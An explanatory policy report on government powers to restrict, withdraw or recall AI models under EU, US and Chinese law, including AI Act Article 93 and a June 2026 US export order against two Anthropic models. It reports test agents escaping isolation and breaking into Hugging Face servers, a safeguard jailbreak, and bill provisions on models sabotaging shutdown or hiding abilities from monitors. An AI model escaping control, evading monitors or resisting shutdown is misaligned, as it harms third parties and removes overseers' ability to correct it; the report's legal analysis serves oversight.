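# Powers to recall general-purpose AI models in the European Union, the United States and China

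## What restricting, withdrawing or recalling an AI model means

Governments can order unsafe cars, medicines and toys off the market, and a few now have, or have improvised, similar powers over artificial intelligence. A government that thinks a released AI model is dangerous must decide what action to order and who must carry it out. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to force two Anthropic models offline. Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service.

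A restriction limits how, where or to whom a company supplies a model. A withdrawal stops further supply. A recall applies to copies or access that users already have, which are returned, disabled or taken out of service. How much any of these orders can achieve depends largely on where the model is physically stored.

### Models, weights and systems

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus a plan for combining them, called an architecture. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to an input, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the open release of advanced AI, explains. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters together with the architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs. In early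 2023, GPT-3.5 was a model, and ChatGPT was the system through which most people used it.

An order against an AI system can leave the underlying model unchanged. In 2023 the Italian Data Protection Authority banned ChatGPT from operating in Italy, partly over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. But as Sun and colleagues point out, the data may already have been embedded in the model, and a remedy aimed at the service could not remove it. A fault can also lie in the system rather than the model. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because components they had added elicited the obscene output. Withdrawing the model would have disrupted every other product built on it.

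Companies supply models in two main ways. A hosted model runs on servers that the company owns or rents, and users reach it over the internet through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. Intermediate arrangements exist, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary at the moment the weights become public.

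### The definitions in the EU Act

The EU AI Act has a more developed vocabulary for removing a model than the US or Chinese rules. The table paraphrases the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3*.

| Term | Meaning | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model | A model of "significant generality" that can competently do many distinct tasks and that others can build into many products; not one in use only for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market | Models |
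| Systemic risk | A risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market through their reach or their actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and able to spread at scale | Models |
| Making available on the market | Supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, paid or free | Systems and models |
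| Withdrawal | Any measure that aims to prevent something in the supply chain from being made available on the market | Systems only |
| Recall | Any measure that aims to return something to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, once deployers have it | Systems only |

The definitions of withdrawal and recall in the last two rows cover AI systems but not general-purpose AI models. EU lawmakers did include the words "or a general-purpose AI model" in the definitions of provider (the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name) and of making available. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, did not close this gap. It added definitions for small and mid-sized companies to *Article 3* and lengthened the one for safety components, but left withdrawal and recall unchanged. The Act does not define restriction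 for either systems or models.

Replacing "system" with "model" in the definitions for AI systems works well enough for withdrawal but fits recall badly. The recall definition covers systems "made available to deployers", and a deployer is someone who uses an AI system for other than personal purposes. A model often goes first to another company, which builds a system from it. It may also go to a hobbyist who downloads the weights for personal use. Read literally, the adapted definition would cover neither recipient.

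Recall is more naturally read as reaching models already supplied. The Act lists withdrawal and recall separately, and a reading that makes one of them redundant needs a better reason than a missing definition. There is some support for the alternative view, that the omission was deliberate and recalling a model adds little to withdrawing it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt machines, classes the Commission's power over models as a power over market availability, and finds that it is the definition of recall that extends the Act's public powers to a system already running. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the phrase "recalling the model from the market", which could describe either a withdrawal or a recall. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point with authority.

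The definition covers any measure "aiming" at return or disabling, so an attempt that misses half the copies is still a recall. A company could therefore comply in full with a well-drafted order and leave the danger largely in place.

Physical products are easier to recall than AI models whose weights users have downloaded. A carmaker can list the cars it sold by serial number, each car is in one place at a time, and a car returned to the dealer is no longer on the road. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 in March 2019, the aircraft were countable and hard to hide. Model weights are files, so a user who sends them back to the provider still has them, and disabling them requires some control over the machine that holds them. A hosted model is easier to recall than a car because no copy has left the company and one change on its servers reaches every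 user.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

EU lawmakers also chose the amount of arithmetic used in training as a proxy for whether a model is capable enough to carry systemic risk. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications). A model with such capabilities is legally classified as having systemic risk.

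For some large language models the European Commission accepts a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, near enough, the weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter for each token as the data passes forward through the network, and about four more as the correction passes back. Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

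6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

That is 20 percent over the threshold. With the same number of parameters, about 8.3 trillion tokens would have reached it. One of the Commission's own examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

The Commission asks only that a company's estimate be accurate to within 30 percent, so the true figure for the 200-billion-parameter model could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. The formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the formula gives too high a total for them.

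The computation counted towards the threshold includes fine-tuning and generating private synthetic training data. A company that produces 100 samples and keeps ten must count the computation for all 100. The count excludes safety testing and the training of a larger "parent" model whose behaviour a smaller one learns to imitate. Excluding the parent's training looks like a real weakness in the threshold, since the smaller model can gain a good deal of ability from computation that is left out of its total.

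According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The company can contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks the capabilities or poses no systemic risk for other reasons, but it bears the burden of proof. Under the guidelines, it cannot argue that good safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risk, which the company must keep managing. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold.

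Training computation also helps determine who is responsible for a modified model. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats someone who modifies another company's model as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For the 200-billion-parameter model, the threshold is 4 × 10^24 operations, far more than most people who adapt a model will use.

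### Three cases

Perez had two language models from rival companies code incidents from a public database of AI harms, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80 percent of these, nobody stopped the system. In 632 incidents a stop was possible but did not happen, more often for lack of legal authority (506) than for lack of technology (126).

The law looks like the main obstacle in that split largely because Perez counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps. Among systems that acted on their own, mostly vehicles and robots, the gap was technical in 30 of 35 incidents. The database also records harms from systems, with little information on whether anyone could have taken the underlying model out of use. That question is easier to answer by considering what an order could physically do in each of three situations.

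An order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is most effective when the company hosts the model itself, even if it has millions of users. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the company can monitor use, cap the number of requests, revoke access, update safeguards or discontinue the model. It can carry out the order quickly and on its own. Withdrawal and recall are nearly the same in this case, because users have no copies of the model and lose access when the company stops supplying it. The order is also reversible, because the weights stay on the company's servers and the government can let the service resume if the order proves to be a mistake.

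Narrower orders are harder to carry out. A restriction to certain users works only if the company can tell them apart. In June 2026, Anthropic was ordered to bar foreign nationals but could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut out everyone. Blocking a country is more practical, though people can disguise where they connect from. Some companies also supply a model through outside cloud services or install it on a customer's own machines, in which case the order may have to cover those firms too. A full shutdown is more disruptive the more widely the model is used, since every product that relies on it through the API fails at the same moment.

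**Case B** is an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The company can take down its download page, stop hosting the model and stop issuing updates, and an online repository can delete its listing. These steps slow new downloads but don't affect copies on other people's computers. The controls from case A no longer work on those copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes how a holder can retrain the model, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, connect it to software tools and pass it on, all without the developer's help or knowledge. The developer cannot even list the holders, because it has no way to observe or trace use after release, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

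The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about decommissioning and also applies it to companies whose model weights leak. A theft can therefore move a model from case A to case B.

A government could still cut off a large share of ordinary users by ordering commercial hosts to stop offering a model. The largest open-weight models take expertise and powerful hardware to run, so many people use them through such hosts. The order would do much less about the people a government is likely to worry about most, since, according to the same framework, the risk of misuse at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors, who can run a copy themselves. The order would also take the model away from researchers and small firms with legitimate uses for it.

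Open-weight models are capable enough for this to matter. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before release in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites this result as a sign that the gap between open and closed models is narrowing.

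**Case C: a model that only its developer uses.** Physically, this should be the easiest case, because the company holds every copy and has no customers to cut off. It can halt the model, limit which employees may run it, or delete the weights. But the terms of product law barely apply. There is no supply to restrict or withdraw, and a recall would return the model to the company that already has it. To have any effect, an order would have to control use inside the company, and officials would need a way to check that it complied.

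Governments would also need to know that the model exists and is causing trouble. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally, with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, some 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, a government that wanted the model shut down would not have known which company to order to do it.

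## The European Commission's power under Article 93

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. National regulators supervise most AI systems, but under Article 88 they can only ask the Commission to act on the models those systems are built on. The Commission works through its AI Office, whose responsible unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web. Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company what to do about a model.

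### The three clauses

The text of Article 93(1) published by the AI Act Service Desk allows the Commission to make three kinds of request "where necessary and appropriate".

Clause (a) covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set out providers' basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Clause (a) does not cover Article 55, which sets out extra duties for models with systemic risk, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Commission can enforce those duties with fines or through clause (b).

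Clause (b) covers measures to mitigate a risk and has stricter conditions. The Commission can request these measures only if its evaluation of the model under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".

Clause (c) covers restriction, withdrawal and recall. It requires no evaluation and no finding that the company broke a rule. These measures only have to meet the general test of being "necessary and appropriate", so the most severe measures have the lightest conditions. This may just be poor drafting, but there are reasons to want light conditions here. An evaluation could take too long in an emergency. And if a company refused for months to meet its basic duties, the Commission would need a way to remove the model without proving a systemic risk that may not exist.

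Article 93(1) also refers simply to "providers". The same article includes the phrase "with systemic risk" where it lets the Commission make a company's commitments binding, so the phrase's absence here is unlikely to be a mistake. Read literally, clause (c) lets the Commission recall a general-purpose model far below the 10^25 threshold.

A company fighting such an order would point out that it makes little sense to require an evaluation before a safety fix but not before a recall. A court would probably address this through proportionality, a general principle of EU law, rather than by adding words to clause (c). A measure is proportionate if it can achieve its aim, no milder measure would work as well, and its burden is not excessive. If a small developer had not published its training-data summary, the Commission would have to ask for it, and probably fine the company, before considering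 a withdrawal. A recall would disrupt every customer who relies on the model and would be very hard to defend over a missing summary. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the Commission could first designate it as having systemic risk, evaluate it and ask for mitigation, unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

### From an alert to an order

The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can start the process by issuing a "qualified alert". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. A simple majority of members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission then informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can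 use its powers to investigate. The Commission can also act without an alert, for example after a complaint under Article 89 from a company that builds on the model.

Next, the Commission usually requests information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can ask for a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

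If the answers are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the Board. *Article 92* also allows it to use outside experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, lets evaluators demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the servers that run it, up to the full access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company turn off logging that would record their tests.

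Before any of these requests, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Most serious cases will probably end this way, since the company keeps its model on the market and the Commission avoids a court case. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings over fines if the company breaks its commitments or the risk changes significantly.

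A company also has a right to be heard. Article 94 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, applies Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on policing products, to model providers. The Commission must give its exact grounds, tell the company how to challenge the measure, and normally allow at least ten working days for a response before acting. If a threat to health, safety or another protected public interest is too urgent for that, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

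The implementing regulation adds interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission can order them before it opens fine proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an infringement is apparent at first sight. This emergency power is in that respect narrower than the ordinary power in clause (c), which does not require an infringement.

It is unclear whether the Commission could lawfully create a power to impose interim bans. The AI Act requires it to write procedures for evaluations and fines, but does not mention interim bans. Lawmakers wrote interim measures directly into the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's main laws on online platforms. A company could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that only lawmakers could grant. The Commission could reply that it can already restrict a model under clause (c)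 and skip the prior hearing in an emergency, so the regulation adds little.

### Why a "request" is binding

Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with an Article 93 request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion:

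0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3 percent is €3 million, so the €15 million limit applies, which is 15 percent of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

These are maximum fines. In setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company made. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and, if the company asks, give access to the file. It generally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Steps such as a request for information restart the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court.

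The fine is the only direct pressure the Act provides, and the Commission cannot switch off a company's servers. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would grow for as long as a company refused to comply, but it only empowers the Commission to impose "fines". A very rich company could in theory decide that its European sales were worth the fine, though the Commission could then open a new case over its continued refusal.

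The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company also normally has two months to ask the EU courts to annul the recall order. Going to court does not automatically suspend the order, so the model must stay off the market during the case unless a judge grants interim relief. Winning two years later may be of little use to the company if the model is out of date within a year.

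Companies had to comply from August 2025 for new models, but have until August 2027 for models on the market before then. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes the Commission's full powers over those older models as starting in August 2027. That is clearly right for fines over duties that do not yet apply, but less clear for clause (c), which does not depend on a breach. The Commission might argue that it can already recall an older model in an emergency, but doing so would be legally risky.

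### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. More than 30 companies received requests, but accounts differ on which ones. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that the requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

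The two companies were under scrutiny because models they were testing that summer had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. On 11 September a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about OpenAI's incidents. Regnier replied that the Commission could restrict, withdraw "or even recall" models "in extreme cases and where necessary". The phrase "extreme cases" describes how the Commission intends to use its discretion and does not appear in Article 93. A company facing a recall in a less than extreme case would certainly quote it.

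By mid-October the AI Office had judged the documents both companies volunteered to be insufficient and had sent them requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to support every stage of enforcement, up to removing models from the market.

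On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So by early December the Commission had taken no Article 93 measure against either company, and it had announced none against anyone else. It can use Article 93 without first opening a formal investigation.

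### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

Two research exemptions in the Act could apply to the incidents, which happened during testing, before the companies had put the models on the EU market. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exemption fits commercial laboratories poorly, because they usually test models in order to sell them. Article 2(8) is the more serious obstacle. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

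The Commission's case, as an unnamed official put it to Euronews, can be set out in four steps:

1. Article 2(8) protects testing, and does not give a model permanent immunity.
2. A model that leaves its test environment and acts on other people's systems is no longer just being tested.
3. OpenAI's incident affected the EU market, since Hugging Face operates worldwide and has customers in the EU.
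4. The Act therefore applies to the incident, and the Commission can enforce it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

One can reasonably read the exemption as covering an activity rather than a model, but it is less clear whether an escape ends the testing. The exception for real-world testing does little to settle this, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial to gather data, and nobody planned these break-ins. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been "put into service".

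The bigger problem is that enforcement requires the company to have broken a duty, even if the exemption no longer applies, and most of the duties apply only to models placed on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of business. A model that breaks into a company's servers has affected the market, but nobody has supplied it. According to the legal analysis in Huxiu, the definitions of model, provider and placing on the market together also appear to leave out a model that is still in testing. Whether these duties apply depends more on publication than on harm. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics can fall under the Act simply by posting their work on sites such as GitHub.

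People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is more promising because it doesn't require the escaped model itself to have been on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic already supply other models in the EU. Under Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers of models with systemic risk should manage those risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including by testing before release. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, that lifecycle starts at the main training run, and later versions that the same company develops from it count as the same model.

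If one of the escaped models shared its main training run with a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission has a decent case that the company mishandled the risks of a marketed model. If it came from a new run and had never been released, Scannell's objection looks right. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may define "the same model" differently.

### Article 93 in the three cases

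Article 93 should work well for a hosted model (case A). In an emergency, the Commission could order the company to cut off European users before hearing its objections. The order would apply only in the EU, the market the Act regulates, so users elsewhere would keep access, unlike under the US order of June 2026.

Under the principle of proportionality, the Commission would have reason to try a restriction first, such as limiting the model to vetted customers or disabling the features that caused the problem. Article 93 applies only to providers. If a cloud company resells access to the model, the Commission would have to make the provider cut off the reseller.

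In case B, where people have already downloaded an open-weight model, the Commission could order the provider to stop supplying it. Article 93 gives the Commission no direct power over a repository or hosting company that only hosts the files, because it is not the provider. The Commission also could not easily fine a provider for failing to retrieve copies it cannot find, since a fine requires intent or negligence. An order to retrieve them might fail the first test of proportionality, because it could not achieve its aim.

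Clause (a) is also weaker for free and open-source models, because the Act excuses their providers from much of the documentation that Article 53 requires unless the model has systemic risk. The transition period would protect some older downloadable models, but not gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025, three days after the cut-off.

Article 93 gives the Commission very little power in case C, where only the developer uses the model. There is no supply to stop, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes one used only for research before release. However, Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that relied on an unreleased model to run its commercial service might therefore be covered.

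The Commission could still question the company as a provider of other models. It might also use interim measures to keep the new model off the EU market, if it could show an apparent infringement. Few duties apply before release, but one is to notify the Commission about a model over the 10^25 threshold. The company could keep running the model internally while interim measures were in force.

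## What US law allows, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

No federal statute lets a US agency recall a general-purpose AI model because it is unsafe. In July 2026 Congress had not yet agreed on a federal framework for AI, which left the technology to state laws and general-purpose statutes, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Legislation was still largely stalled at the start of December, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for federal oversight of advanced models, but only on a voluntary basis, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

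Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department took two models offline anyway, using a law about exports.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Commerce ordered it by letter to suspend access to the models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online. Commerce granted partial relief on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June.

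Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The letter was formally a restriction, since Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but it worked as a recall in practice. Wilful breaches of export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison, which helps explain why Anthropic switched the models off before arguing its case.

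Both sides accept that someone found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), but they disagree about how much it mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's account, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated the jailbreak. He said the administration issued the export order as a last resort, after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model. He also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

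Anthropic said that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. It added that its own staff, outside testers and the US and UK governments had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a method that defeated them broadly.

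Outsiders could in principle check the comparison with other models. If GPT-5.5 could do the same work, attackers lost little when Fable 5 was switched off. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description of the danger. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and its statement that evening did not say whether it had refused an earlier request. Anthropic and the government were also already on bad terms. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This hostility is a reason to distrust the process, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak was harmless.

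### Commerce's legal argument

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The order is lawful only if export law covers the models and a foreigner's remote use of them counts as an export. The provisions Commerce cited must also fit the facts, and the law must allow Commerce to impose the control by private letter.

**The argument that the models are covered items is fairly strong.** The Export Administration Regulations cover intangible "technology" as well as goods, and Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest fit. A Biden-era rule had put model weights on the government's control list, and the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. This weakens Commerce's position somewhat, but controls based on how a buyer will use an item can still apply to items that are not on the list.

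The regulations also exempt widely disseminated software, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption. That argument seems weak for a hosted model, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but Anthropic had not given them copies.

The legal argument for the order is most likely to fail on the claim that remote use is an export. The letter covered sending the models abroad and their "release" to foreign nationals inside the United States. The law calls such a release a deemed export and treats it as an export to the person's home country. But a user who types a question and gets an answer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In a 2016 rule, Commerce said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. It has also treated cloud computing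 as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce's best reply relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access looks more like a transfer of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. The analogy is good but not decisive, because the drafters of the regulations made that choice about software and have made none about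 AI answers.

Rozenshtein suggests another argument Commerce could make. The regulations define technology as information "necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be an export. That argument would support an order against particular kinds of answer. To justify cutting off all foreign users, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. That would depend on the disputed jailbreak.

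The first cited provision, 15 CFR 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses and users linked to specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order covered a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian intelligence officer, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence use the models served. The second provision, 50 USC 4817, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It is broad enough to cover AI, but it requires the government to follow a procedure.

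On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Secretary for the factual basis of any military-intelligence finding. In the same letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817 and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process. Commerce seems to have relied on the military-intelligence provision to act quickly and on section 4817 to act broadly, and it is not obvious that the two can be combined that way.

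**A letter can replace a public rule.** Commerce has fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concerned dealings with particular customers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented. But Commerce addressed it to one company about two named products, as such letters are meant to do. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most of Commerce's decisions under it from the usual federal requirements for public comment and court review. The use of a letter is therefore probably the easiest part of the order to defend, provided that the provision behind it applies.

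The exemption from ordinary court review also means that a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on those grounds in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed the order went beyond both the export-control statute and the emergency-powers statute. The Next Web (2026) reports that it asked the judge to vacate the order. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which left little for the court to vacate. No ruling on the merits appears to have followed, so Commerce could rely on the same legal theory again.

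### Other federal powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, so in this respect the act is better suited than export law to controlling remote access. But it bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The existing emergency order on information technology doesn't help much, because the government designed it for imports.

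The Defense Production Act mainly helps the government get things made. It lets the president put government contracts ahead of other orders and allocate scarce materials. In 2023 the Biden administration used the act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report safety tests. Using it to stop a company from supplying a product would be at least as big a legal stretch as what Commerce did.

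The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models. In a 2021 settlement, the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to destroy face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on children's data. The Commission brought those cases because it believed the companies had obtained or used the data unlawfully. It would need far longer than a weekend to act against a model that is dangerous because it is good at hacking, since it would have to show that the company had deceived its customers, or had caused them substantial harm that they could not avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh.

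### Proposals for a shutdown power

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, says the June order proves that a statute is needed. He argues that the government had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument" that offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. On 23 July, he and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to cut off individual accounts, stop a model from running, or shut it down. After a "covered incident", the Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger.

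Covered incidents include a model sabotaging an order to shut it down, hiding its abilities from monitors, or escaping its developer's control. They also include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A company that defied an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day.

Yet the bill would probably not have applied in June, because nobody had reported deaths or large losses and the fear was that people would misuse Fable 5, not that it would act on its own. The bill doesn't clearly cover OpenAI's July testing incident either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. One could argue, as the European Commission does about its own law, that a test ends when the model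 gets out, but OpenAI had still not released the model.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further. According to PolicyRisk, if a frontier model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit work on it, its deployment, and even its use inside the company. If it had been law in June, the dispute would have been about whether the jailbreak met that standard, which is a better question than whether a chat counts as an export.

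In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that they were still discussing how much power to give the government.

Two days before the Commerce letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models. His fuller proposal, published on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would let the government stop internal training as well as releases. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he also wants thresholds that hold back more capable models unless safety and security have kept up.

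| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Reach | Appeal or time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A covered incident that has already happened, outside testing | Systems offered to others that took over $100 million of computing to develop and earned at least $500 million the year before | Petition within 48 hours, which does not suspend the order; federal appeals court within 60 days | In House committee in late November |
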